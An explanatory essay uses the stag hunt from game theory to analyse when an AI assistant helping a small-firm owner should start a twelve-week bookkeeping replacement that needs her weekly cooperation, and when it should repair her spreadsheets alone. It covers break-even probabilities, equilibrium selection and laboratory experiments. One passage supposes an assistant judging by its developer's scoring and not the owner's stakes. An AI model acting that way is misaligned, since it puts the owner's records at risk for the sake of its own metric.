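# When an AI agent should rely on people to carry through an ambitious joint plan

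## The choice between an ambitious joint plan and a safe option

The stag hunt is a standard model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It describes a choice between an ambitious joint plan, which succeeds only if both partners do their part, and a smaller, safe option that each can carry out alone. Philosophers have used the model to think about the social contract, and economists have used it to think about bank runs and teamwork. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on a person's behalf, now face the same choice because they often cannot finish ambitious work without that person's help.

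For example, an AI assistant might work for the owner of a small firm that keeps its books in old spreadsheets full of errors. The assistant can replace them with a proper bookkeeping system, which takes twelve weeks and requires the owner to supply something every week that only she can provide, such as missing receipts or a decision about how to classify an old payment. Or it can repair the spreadsheets by itself. A finished replacement is worth 90, in arbitrary units. If the owner gives up partway, the records are split between the spreadsheets and the new system, and the result is worth 20. The repair is worth 60, or 65 if the owner has done her share of the preparation anyway, because tidier records make for a better repair.

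| The assistant's choice | The owner does her part | The owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the system (joint plan) | 90 (R) | 20 (S) |
| Repair the spreadsheets (safe option) | 65 (T) | 60 (P) |

By convention, R is the payoff from joint success, S from being let down, T from playing safe while the partner does their part, and P from both playing safe. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) used the same four values in one of the sixteen games they gave to students at Brown University.

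The game also needs payoffs for the owner. The usual simplification is to give her the same four numbers with the roles exchanged, so she gets 20 if she spends weeks preparing for a system that the assistant never builds. This fits the case only roughly, mainly because she would bear most of the loss from a failed replacement whichever of them caused it, but it is good enough to show how the game works.

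### Two equilibria

The mathematician John Nash defined an equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

The bookkeeping table has two such outcomes. If both are working on the replacement and the assistant switches to the repair, its payoff falls from 90 to 65. If both are playing safe and the assistant switches to the replacement, its payoff falls from 60 to 20. The owner would also lose by switching in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. The two mismatched outcomes are not, because either player would gain by switching to match the other.

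Any two-player game with this pattern is a stag hunt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the condition is that R exceeds both T and P, which both exceed S. The name comes from the *Discourse on Inequality*, where Rousseau imagines early humans with only a crude idea of mutual commitment. Men hunting a deer each understood that they had to stay at their posts. But a man who saw a hare within reach would chase it "without scruple", with little thought for the deer his companions would lose.

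Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, calls this "a story that became a game", and the game is tidier than the story. Rousseau gives no values for the hare or for a share of the deer, and no odds that a loyal party of hunters will catch anything. His hunter joins the hunt and takes up his post before abandoning it, whereas a player in the game chooses at the outset. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* keeps some of this in its version, in which two hunters lose sight of each other and each has to decide whether to carry on with the common plan. One could object that a man who runs after the hare so readily wants it more, at that moment, than his share of the deer, in which case he is not playing a stag hunt. The bookkeeping example combines features of both, since the assistant chooses at the start, as in the game, but the owner can stop doing her part in any of twelve weeks,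 as in the story.

Skyrms finds the same structure in two of David Hume's examples. Two men in a rowing boat get nowhere unless both row, and the worst outcome for either is to row alone. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that if he doesn't do his part, the whole project fails.

Nash's definition does not determine which equilibrium the players should expect. Theorists have proposed stricter definitions to rule out implausible equilibria. But *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) points out that both equilibria of a stag hunt satisfy all the established ones, because in each a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off. In their general theory of equilibrium selection, published in 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria that can favor different equilibria.

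The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. In the example, it is the joint plan, which gives each player 90, while the safe option gives each 60. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players take the action that is best if the partner is equally likely to choose either action. At those odds, the replacement averages (90 + 20)/2 = 55 and the repair averages (65 + 60)/2 = 62.5, so the safe option is risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten's more general test multiplies together what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A player who deviates alone loses 40 from the safe equilibrium and 25 from the joint plan, so the products are 1,600 for the safe equilibrium and 625 for the joint plan.

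The criteria diverge because of strategic uncertainty, which means that a player may know every payoff and still not know what the other player will do. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate this with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a person you cannot talk to accepts a similar bet, and lose a far larger sum if that person declines. You can both see that you would be richer if you both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand.

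### The break-even probability

Even odds are only a convention, and an assistant that knows something about the owner can do better. Let p be the probability of her follow-through, meaning that she does her part until the replacement is complete. The expected payoffs of the two choices are then:

Joint plan: pR + (1 − p)S = 90p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 70p

Safe option: pT + (1 − p)P = 65p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 5p

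Setting the two equal and collecting the terms in p gives p × ((R − T) + (P − S)) = P − S. The break-even probability, above which the joint plan has the higher expected payoff, is therefore

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 40 / (25 + 40) = 40/65, or about 62%.

In the formula, P − S is what the assistant loses by relying on an owner who drops out, here 40. R − T is what it gives up by choosing the safe option when the owner would have followed through, here 25. The joint plan is therefore the better choice only if the odds in favour of follow-through are better than 40 to 25, or 1.6 to 1.

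Dal Bó and colleagues call one minus the break-even probability the size of the joint plan's "basin of attraction", which is about 38% here. This is the largest chance of being let down at which relying on the partner is still the best reply. The joint plan is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than 50%, meaning that the break-even probability is below 50%.

The 62% requirement applies to the whole twelve weeks, which makes it stricter than it may sound. If the owner had a 4% chance of giving up each week, she would reach the end about 61% of the time, and the assistant would do slightly better by repairing the spreadsheets.

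The figure depends heavily on the payoffs. Each row of the table below changes one number in the example and keeps the rest the same.

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None (success 90, abandonment 20) | 62% |
| Abandonment is worth 10 | 67% |
| Abandonment is worth 35 | 50% |
| Abandonment is worth 50 | 29% |
| Success is worth 80 | 73% |
| Success is worth 105 | 50% |
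| Success is worth 165 | 29% |

Adding a little more than 15 to either the prize or what the firm can salvage from a failure makes the joint plan risk-dominant. Beyond that point, raising the salvage value lowers the break-even probability faster than raising the prize does. Getting it down to 29% takes a total increase of 30 in salvage value or 75 in the prize. If an abandoned replacement were worth as much as the repair, the break-even probability would be zero, which no finite prize can achieve. Large losses from failure can raise the break-even probability just as strongly. Dal Bó and colleagues compare two stag hunts that differ only in the payoff for being let down, which is −1 in one and −100 in the other. The formula gives break-even probabilities of 33% and 98%, although both games have the same equilibria.

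This reasoning assumes that the payoffs can sensibly be averaged. A firm that would struggle to survive a botched replacement should not treat a loss of 30 as merely cancelling a gain of 30. Dal Bó and colleagues note that for a risk-averse player, the joint plan's basin is smaller and the required probability is higher. When the payoffs are finely balanced, attitude to risk alone can decide the choice. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained learning agents on a repeated stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, where the break-even probability is one half. The more risk-averse agents settled on the safe outcome, and the less risk-averse ones settled on the joint plan. The joint plan then lost much of its value when the partner became unreliable.

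### The difference from a prisoner's dilemma

The value of T determines whether the game is a stag hunt or a better-known game. Suppose the owner's preparation raised the value of the repair to 85. The assistant would then forgo only 5 by playing safe with a reliable owner, and the break-even probability would be 40/45, or 89%. If the repair were worth 95, the formula would give 40/35, or 114%, which is higher than any probability can be. No degree of confidence in the owner could then justify the joint plan, because the repair would be worth more even if she were certain to follow through.

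When T is greater than R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs T > R > P > S. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Mutual confession is the only equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that raising the reward (R) above the temptation (T) turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

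The two games call for different kinds of caution. A selfish partner in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting even when sure that the other will cooperate, so reassurance doesn't help. In a stag hunt, a selfish partner who expects the other to go through with the joint plan wants to go through with it too. An owner who cares only about her own payoff still prefers 90 to 65. She may drop out because she doubts the assistant or has a busy month, but she gains nothing by letting it start and then deserting it. According to Skyrms, what is rational in the stag hunt depends on what each player thinks the other will do, and reaching the better equilibrium takes "a measure of trust".

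*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) found a similar pattern in artificial agents that had to infer a partner's intentions when random errors sometimes altered the partner's moves. An agent that explicitly tracked its uncertainty about the partner had a marked advantage in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but most of that advantage disappeared in the stag hunt. The proposed explanation is that a stag hunter has no exploitative strategy to guard against, so misreading the partner's intent does less harm. For the bookkeeping assistant, this suggests that the owner's motives matter less than how likely she is to still be sending receipts in week eleven.

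### What the simple rule assumes

The calculation implies that an assistant should rely on the person if the probability that they will follow through is higher than the break-even probability. This rule is correct under four assumptions, but all four will rarely hold in a real firm.

The formula gives the threshold but takes the chance of follow-through as known, so the assistant has to estimate that chance separately. Near the threshold, a modest error is enough to reverse the choice. At 65%, the replacement is worth 65.5 on average and the repair 63.25, which narrowly favors going ahead. If the true figure is 55%, the repair is better by 4.25. An estimate of 85%, by contrast, could be 20 points too high and the replacement would still be better. Assuming even odds does not solve the problem, because a default of 50% uses no information about this particular owner. Van Damme and Carlsson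 describe selection rules that simply postulate a form of uncertainty as somewhat ad hoc.

The calculation also uses the same p in both lines, which assumes that the owner's behaviour doesn't depend on the assistant's choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes on this point between decision theory, which treats the likelihood of an outcome as a fact of nature, and game theory, in which it depends on how the other players reason. The owner is more likely to keep sending receipts if she can see a new system taking shape than if the assistant has gone back to the spreadsheets. Let p be her chance of follow-through once the assistant has started the replacement, and q her chance of doing the preparation if it chooses the repair. The assistant then compares 20 + 70p with 60 + 5q, and the threshold for p lies between 57% and 64%, depending on q. In this example q hardly matters,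 so the assistant mainly needs to estimate how the owner will behave after the work has begun, which may be quite different from her behaviour so far.

Decision theorists disagree about cases where one player's choice is evidence about the other's without influencing it, for instance because the two think alike. Evidential decision theorists would still use the two separate probabilities, while causal decision theorists would count only the choice's effects. Both camps can accept separate probabilities when the assistant's work encourages the owner.

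The rule also treats the matter as a single decision, and the table has only one payoff for abandonment. But giving up in week two wastes far less than giving up in week eleven, and in between the assistant learns how the owner behaves and could change course. The two will also probably work together again, which can change the game itself. Skyrms shows this with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, with a 60% chance of another round after each one. Each player either always defects, or cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. Over the whole run, two cooperators get 7.5 each on average and two defectors get 5 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator with 4. Those are the payoffs of a stag hunt with a break-even probability of two thirds. Repetition has removed the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner,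 but each player still needs to be confident that the other will cooperate.

Finally, applying the rule requires deciding whose payoffs go in the table. In standard game theory each player considers only their own payoffs, and different players' numbers are not comparable, so a 20 for the assistant and a 20 for the owner need not be equally bad. An assistant that works for someone else has no obvious payoffs of its own. If its developers score it on completed projects, it may count an abandoned replacement as a minor failure, while the owner has lost weeks of work and has her accounts in disorder before a tax deadline. Suppose abandonment is worth 20 by the assistant's scoring and 0 to the owner, and the other three numbers are the same for both. Her break-even probability is then 60/85, or about 71%. If the probability of follow-through is 65%, an assistant that used its own table would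 begin the replacement, although by the owner's table it should repair the spreadsheets.

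## Arguments for the better equilibrium and for the safer one

If the payoffs alone determined which equilibrium sensible players reach, the assistant could choose correctly from the payoff table without estimating the owner's reliability. Several game theorists have looked for an argument that the payoffs do determine this, but they disagree about which equilibrium it favours, and Harsanyi changed his mind.

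### Payoff dominance as part of rationality

In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. Van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) derives their theory from three requirements. A theory of rational play should recommend exactly one strategy to each player. No player should gain by departing from the recommendation. The recommendation should depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on who is playing or what happened before.

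Applied to the stag hunt, the argument is that rational players know the correct theory and know that their partners know it. Riskiness matters only to players who are unsure what the others will do. When one equilibrium is better for everyone, rational players can see that they should all aim for it, so each can be sure of the others and should do their part.

The problem is the claim that rational players will be sure of what their partners will do. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that the joint plan is the best action only for a player who expects the partner to choose it, and the partner is in the same position. The usual assumptions of game theory give neither player a reason to expect the other to choose the plan.

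The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking would not help. If the owner does her part, she gets 90 when the assistant builds the new system and 20 when it doesn't. If she plays safe, she gets 65 when it builds the system and 60 when it doesn't. Either way, she gets more if the assistant builds the system, so she would promise to do her part whatever she intended, and the assistant would learn nothing from her promise.

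Harsanyi and Selten conceded in a postscript that players could not be expected to reach the better equilibrium unless payoff dominance was already "part of the rationality concept they are using". Gold and Colman report that Aumann's argument later persuaded Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) instead measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses those measures to estimate a theoretical probability for each equilibrium, and takes the most probable one as the solution.

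A simpler game called Hi-Lo provides a good defence of the original ranking. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, and it is hard to see how a rational person could do otherwise. Yet standard theory cannot recommend High, because each player again has a reason to choose it only if the other does. Payoff dominance at least fills this gap in the standard account of rationality. But Hi-Lo is a poor guide to the bookkeeping game because High is also the risk-dominant choice, which means the intuition in its favour supports both principles equally.

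An assistant working with one owner will find it hardest to accept the requirement that context never matters. If she has already abandoned two bookkeeping systems, Harsanyi and Selten's theory still gives the same recommendation as for an owner who has never missed a deadline, provided the payoffs are the same. They could reply that two failures suggest the payoffs are different, perhaps because weekly record-keeping is more of a burden to her than the payoff table assumes. That is reasonable, but the assistant then has to infer her payoffs from her past behaviour, which is no easier than estimating how likely she is to follow through. The theory also relies on common knowledge of rationality, meaning that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. This assumption fails for an owner who forgets the receipts in a busy month, because she is not calculating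 best replies.

### Reasoning as a team

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach tried to explain the choice of the better equilibrium by changing the question each player asks. A team reasoner asks "What do we want?" and then works out their own part in achieving it, whereas an ordinary player asks what they want themselves and what to do about it, given what their partner is likely to do.

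They start from the premise that a group can be an agent with goals, as an individual can. A person who identifies with a group looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group, which in the bookkeeping game is clearly the joint plan. If both partners identify with the pair, and both know this, each does their part. This avoids the circle because team reasoners compare whole combinations of actions, so they don't have to predict what their partner will do before ranking their own options.

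Goodwill alone would not achieve this. Suppose each partner cared about the average of the two payoffs instead of their own. Joint success would still count as 90 and playing safe together as 60, while a mismatch would count as 42.5. The break-even probability would fall from 62% to 27%, but both equilibria would remain, so each partner would still have to guess what the other would do.

Bacharach allowed for partners who might not reason as a team, and used ω (omega) for the probability that a player does. His team reasoners choose whatever gives the team the best expected result. Suppose the assistant always reasons this way, and the owner does so with probability ω and otherwise plays safe. If the team's goal is the average payoff, relying on her is worth 90ω + 42.5(1 − ω), which beats 60 when ω is above 37%. This uses the earlier simplification that she gets 65 if she leaves the assistant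 to continue alone. If an abandoned replacement is worth only 20 to her as well, which is more realistic, ω must exceed 57%.

In Sugden's more cautious version, players reason as a team only when they have some assurance that their partner will too, which Gold and Colman take to mean that ω must be 1. The two theories differ in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Bacharach's team reasoner, unlike Sugden's, may cooperate even when certain that the partner will defect, because the pair then gets 5 in total instead of 2. Taken literally, Sugden's condition would rule out nearly every ambitious plan with a real person. To apply Bacharach's theory, the assistant would need a value for ω.

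Neither version shows that people ought to think as a team. Gold and Colman doubt that this can be shown by appealing to instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to given ends, because we have to decide whose ends count before we can judge the means. They think a moral argument is more likely to succeed. Bacharach treated identifying with a group as a psychological process, and suggested that games with one outcome that is best for everyone tend to trigger it.

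It is also doubtful whether the owner would think of herself and a piece of software as "we". The best reply is that she may not need to see the assistant as more than a tool. If she trusts the tool to work, she has no partner to second-guess. She can ask what she should do to get her books in order, and the answer is to supply the receipts. But this only removes her doubt about the assistant. The assistant still has reason to doubt her, because she may decide to supply receipts and then stop before week eleven.

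### How slight doubts spread

Harsanyi and Selten based risk dominance on a thought experiment, which van Damme and Carlsson describe in their paper on stag hunts. An outside observer doesn't know how likely each player thinks the partner is to choose the joint plan, so the observer treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In the bookkeeping game, a player chooses the joint plan only if they think the partner is more than 62% likely to choose it, so the observer gives each player a 38% chance of choosing it. If the players start from the observer's prediction, both play safe because 38% is below the 62% threshold.

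This argument has an obvious weakness, which is that a partner does not choose at random. Gold and Colman object to a similar argument about Hi-Lo, which starts from even odds. They argue that a rational partner would follow the same reasoning and so would be certain to make the choice it recommends, which contradicts the even odds. In the stag hunt, the starting assumption fails for the same reason, but the conclusion still holds because playing safe is also the best reply to a partner who is certain to play safe.

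Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived something like even odds instead of assuming them. In a global game, each player has only a private, slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, step-by-step elimination of bad choices forces both players into the risk-dominant equilibrium.

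Van Damme uses a small stag hunt to show how this happens, and his method also works for the bookkeeping game. The repair is worth x if the partner plays safe and x + 5 if the partner does their part, where x has so far been 60. The replacement is still worth 90 or 20, and the owner's payoffs mirror the assistant's. Now suppose neither player knows x exactly. At first, both consider all values from 0 to 100 equally likely. Each then gets an estimate that may be off by up to 1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely and the two players' errors independent.

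1. A player whose estimate is above 85 plays safe whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, the repair is worth more than 90 on average, and if not, it is worth far more than 20.
2. Now take an assistant whose estimate is exactly 85. The owner's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, and if it is higher, she plays safe. The chance that she does her part is therefore at most one half. The replacement is then worth at most 55 on average and the repair at least 85, so the assistant plays safe by a wide margin. It would also do so at estimates a little below 85, down to about 83.4.
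3. Both players can work this out, so each knows that the other plays safe at any estimate above 83.4. The same reasoning then brings the line down to about 82.0, and further rounds lower it again.
4. The line stops falling when even odds no longer favour the repair. At even odds the replacement is worth 55 and the repair x + 2.5, so the line stops at 52.5.
5. The same process works upwards from the bottom. Below 20, even an abandoned replacement is worth more than the repair, so the joint plan is best whatever the partner does. That region spreads upwards until it also reaches 52.5.

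The only rule that survives is to build the replacement if the estimate is below 52.5 and repair the spreadsheets if it is above. When x is really 60, both players repair the spreadsheets, even though both can be sure that x is between 58 and 62 and that each would gain roughly 30 from the joint plan. The result is the same if the errors are a hundred times smaller, but it takes more rounds to reach.

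Doubt about the other player's estimate spreads step by step. An assistant whose estimate is 60 knows that the owner's is at most 62. But an owner whose estimate is 62 cannot rule out that the assistant's is 64, and an assistant whose estimate is 64 cannot rule out that the owner's is 66. Thirteen such steps lead past 85, where playing safe needs no further justification.

Few people would reason through thirteen steps. According to Gold and Colman, players in experiments on strategic thinking most often reason one step ahead, and next most often two. Two rounds of elimination only lower the line to 82, so they don't settle what to do about a repair worth 60. A defender of the argument could reply that nobody has to go through the whole chain, because a player who assumes even odds reaches the same answer at once, and the chain shows that the players' information supports even odds at the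 dividing line. That reply is fair when each player knows only that the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower. It is less convincing when the assistant has worked for the owner for a year and probably knows more than that.

The kind of doubt also matters. Van Damme and Carlsson give their own counterexample, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. A hunter cannot infer from his own luck whether the other has met a hare, so the doubt does not spread, and hunting the stag can remain an equilibrium. With the bookkeeping payoffs, the joint plan remains an equilibrium as long as each partner's chance of distraction is at most 38%. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right model depends on the context. An owner's busy month looks much more like meeting a hare than like misreading the payoffs.

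Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) give a more general result in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. They call an equilibrium p-dominant if each player does best by playing their part in it whenever the other is at least p likely to do the same. The joint plan meets this condition if p is at least 62%, and the safe option if p is at least 38%. Players' doubts about what others know lead them to an equilibrium if its minimum p is below the "belief potential", a number that depends on how information is distributed between them.

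In the bookkeeping case, the owner can also watch the assistant work. Once it has started the replacement, she doesn't have to guess what it will choose, so their doubts about each other's doubts are unlikely to build up. The assistant still faces ordinary uncertainty about what she will do.

### Why rare mistakes favour the safer equilibrium

A different argument for risk dominance assumes very little rationality. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) modelled a population in which more successful strategies spread, while a few players occasionally switch at random. Peyton Young published closely related work the same year. In such models, a population can stay in either equilibrium for a long time, but random switches eventually push it out.

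A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it over the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Suppose 100 people meet at random to play the bookkeeping game. Every so often, one of them reconsiders and nearly always picks the action that does better against the current mix. The joint plan does better when more than about 62% of people choose it. If everyone is choosing the joint plan, 39 people have to switch by mistake before playing safe becomes better. If everyone is playing safe, 62 have to switch by mistake before the joint plan becomes better.

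Halving the rate of mistakes makes the escape from the safe equilibrium, which needs 62 mistakes, about eight million times less likely relative to the escape from the better one, which needs 39. As mistakes become rarer, the population therefore spends almost all its time playing safe, and only the safe equilibrium is stochastically stable. Kandori and colleagues showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium wins in every symmetric game with two actions and two strict equilibria. When both actions have the same worst-case payoff, as in Hi-Lo, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one.

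This result is hard to apply to a single decision because it describes where a whole population ends up after a very long time, while the assistant faces one owner for twelve weeks. When mistakes are rare, it may take longer than any firm will last for 39 mistakes to occur in the same direction faster than the other players can correct them. Until then, the population stays in whichever equilibrium it started in, so its history is a better guide than the theorem.

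The best answer to this objection is that an assistant's choice is rarely a one-off. A developer may deploy the same assistant to thousands of firms and keep adjusting it based on what worked, while owners learn from one another whether these projects are worth the effort. A few badly timed failures could then lead assistants and owners to settle into making small repairs instead of taking on ambitious joint work. The developer therefore has reason to track how often owners follow through across all those firms, but the assistant still doesn't know which kind of owner it has.

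### Attitudes to risk

The long-run result also depends on the learners' attitude to risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, studied learners who value an uncertain payoff X at (1/β) log E[e^(βX)], where E is the average over what the partner might do. When β is zero, this is the ordinary expected payoff. A positive β makes the learner risk-seeking by giving extra weight to good outcomes, while a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones.

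To find the new break-even probability, one replaces each payoff in the usual formula with e raised to the power of β times that payoff. For the bookkeeping game, this gives:

| β | Value of an even chance of 90 or 20 | Break-even probability | Long-run equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 (risk-averse) | 44 | 77% | Safe option |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 55 | 62% | Safe option |
| 0.02 (risk-seeking) | 66 | 43% | Joint plan |

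The switch happens at a β of about 0.013, where the break-even probability is one half. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that exactly one such cutoff exists in every symmetric game of this kind where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, provided the population is large enough. The pattern is the same whether all mistakes are equally likely or mistakes that lower the payoff more are rarer, although the cutoff may differ. If one equilibrium is both better and safer, it prevails whatever the learners' attitude to risk.

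Making assistants more risk-seeking could produce more successful joint plans in a large population where everyone shares the new attitude. But a developer can only change the assistant, and the owner keeps her own attitude to risk. For one assistant and one owner, a higher β makes the replacement look more attractive to the assistant without making the owner any more likely to send the receipts. Mohammadi and colleagues also study two separate populations with different attitudes, which is closer to an assistant paired with a person, but the general case remains unsolved when costly mistakes are rarer.

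### When the principles are useful

All these arguments substitute for knowledge of the partner. Payoff dominance in effect treats follow-through as certain, and risk dominance treats it as a coin toss. Bacharach's theory needs a value for ω, and the evolutionary models use the habits of a population. An assistant with good evidence about the owner can estimate her chance of follow-through directly. If the evidence points to an 80% chance, the replacement is worth 76 on average and the repair 64, even though the repair is risk-dominant. If it points to 40%, the replacement is worth 48 and the repair 62, and the assistant has no reason to start the replacement just because joint success would be better for both. The estimate must account for how the assistant's own choice affects her, but it doesn't have to assume that she is perfectly rational.

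The principles are more useful when the assistant knows almost nothing about the owner, as in its first week at the firm. If the joint plan were both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, even odds of her following through would justify it, and the assistant could start without studying her first. In the example the two criteria conflict, and the repair is better by 7.5 at even odds. The repair is therefore a sensible default, but a weak one, because the assistant should abandon it if evidence raised its estimate of her follow-through from 50% to 65%. The assistant still has a reason to look for that evidence, because the replacement is payoff-dominant and would leave both of them better off if it succeeded.

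## What people do when they depend on one another

An assistant that knows nothing about a particular owner can still consider how people usually behave when they face the same payoffs. Economists have run stag hunts in laboratories since the early 1990s, and for a while their results conflicted. Dal Bó and colleagues quote the conclusion of one early experiment that "coordination failures always occur", but in a later one, players chose the joint plan more often than not.

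### Neither principle predicts what people choose

To find the cause of the disagreement, Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 players in 90 sessions. The players could not talk to each other, and they changed partners from period to period. In the two games where the joint plan was risk-dominant, most players were choosing it by the eighth period. Where the safe option was risk-dominant, the share of players choosing the joint plan by then ranged from none to all, depending on the session.

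Across all the games, people chose the joint plan more often when its break-even probability was lower, and the pattern grew stronger with experience. But nearly three quarters of the games had break-even probabilities between 67% and 80%, which left most of the range untested. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. In each of fifteen periods, players had a new anonymous partner and made a choice in each of sixteen stag hunts shown on one screen. Joint success always paid 90 and playing safe together always paid 60, while the other two payoffs varied.

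The table shows eight of the sixteen games, ordered by break-even probability. The game with 65 and 20 has the bookkeeping payoffs.

| Playing safe while the partner does their part (T) | Being let down (S) | Break-even probability | Chose the joint plan in period 1 | In period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
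| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

A majority chose the joint plan in eleven of the sixteen games at the start and in only seven by the end. If people followed payoff dominance, every figure in the last two columns would be 100%. Risk dominance predicted their choices better, since the seven games with a majority at the end were all among the eight in which the joint plan was risk-dominant. But risk dominance cannot explain why 97% chose the joint plan in one of those eight games, 57% in another and 40% in a third.

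The break-even probability explains more, though it doesn't rank the games perfectly either. Half the players were still choosing the joint plan in the game that required 80% confidence, compared with 40% in the game that required only 47%. One difference is that players who were let down lost 20 points in the first game and 40 in the second. In the last period, each point of loss from being let down lowered the share choosing the joint plan by nearly twice as much as each point of gain from joint success raised it. In the middle of the tested range, the two count equally in the break-even formula.

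Reducing the loss from a failed joint plan can make people much more willing to attempt it. With T at 65, raising the payoff for being let down from 20 to 40 increased the share choosing the joint plan in period 15 from 20% to 84%. In the bookkeeping case, that would mean making an abandoned replacement worth 40 to the firm. The same people played both games side by side, so differences between players cannot explain the increase.

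Sessions also varied widely around these averages, even though all the players were Brown undergraduates reading the same instructions. In the game with payoffs of 25 and 10, the share of players choosing the joint plan rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. The break-even probability was 43%, so a newcomer who wanted to earn the most should have chosen the joint plan in the first of these sessions and played safe in the second.

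Fear of gambling doesn't seem to explain the players' caution. In a second version, with another 70 students, points set the chance of winning $35, so 90 points meant a 90% chance. A player who can win only one prize should want the highest chance of winning it, which in theory removes the effect of risk aversion. Average earnings for any given outcome were the same in both versions. Choices differed significantly in three of the sixteen games in period 1 and in none by period 15. Dal Bó and colleagues call the method "an attempt to induce risk neutral preferences", and there is some doubt whether such lotteries work as intended. Still, the simplest reading is that players held back because they doubted each other. With at most $35 at stake, the result is weak evidence about how an owner would act if she could lose her records before a tax deadline.

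### The same payoffs in a different setting

Dal Bó and colleagues then had 68 new players play only the bookkeeping game, again for fifteen periods with changing partners. When it was one game among sixteen, the share choosing the joint plan had fallen from 47% to 20%. When it was the only game, the share started significantly higher and rose with experience. The researchers show the share for each period only in a graph, and describe it as reaching "high levels". A second game, with payoffs of 45 and 30, also produced more joint play when it was the only game.

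The threshold was 62% in both settings, but the best choice differed. Among the players with sixteen games, even the opening rate of 47% was too low. Relying on a random partner was worth 53 on average, while playing safe was worth 62. By the last period, relying on a partner was worth 34 and playing safe 61. In the single game, the share of players who relied on others rose, which suggests that most groups were above the threshold, because players who lose by relying on others tend to stop.

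An assistant that based its estimate on the first experiment would therefore choose the safe option even with people who were mostly willing to do their part. It would badly underestimate the probability that they would do so, despite having the payoffs right. Evidence about that probability has to come from people in a similar setting.

The cause of the difference is still unclear. Sixteen games are harder to think about than one, so Dal Bó and colleagues tested a single game with five possible actions instead of two. People behaved much as they had in the simple single game, which is evidence against the number of options as the explanation. There is better evidence that the games affected each other. Players were more likely to choose the joint plan in a game when the games next to it on the screen had lower break-even probabilities, although the effect was statistically clear only in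 period 1. Perhaps people who see several games in which playing safe is sensible carry the habit over to the rest. The experiment did not vary how busy anyone was, so it does not show that an owner with many projects is less reliable.

### What the break-even probability leaves out

Two games with the same break-even probability can produce different behaviour. In an experiment by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), joint success paid 45 and being let down paid nothing in all three games. Playing safe together paid 40, 20 or 12, and the payoff for playing safe alone was set to keep the break-even probability at 80%. The games differed in how much a player gained by making the better choice, which the researchers called the optimization premium. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that behaviour settled faster and responded more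 strongly to players' beliefs when this premium was larger. They also note that another experiment found no difference between two games with different premiums.

The result makes sense if people are slow to correct choices that are only slightly worse for them. An owner who gains only slightly by doing her part at the right time may not respond much to what she expects the assistant to do, so her behavior is harder to predict from her payoffs.

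*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) describes two games that match even more closely. Both have a break-even probability of 54% and the same optimization premium, but joint success is better than playing safe by a wider margin in the second. Over 75 rounds, the share of people choosing the joint plan fell from 64% to 50% in the first game and rose from 81% to 88% in the second. A larger prize seems to attract people even when the break-even probability stays the same. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) also found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each affect choices independently.

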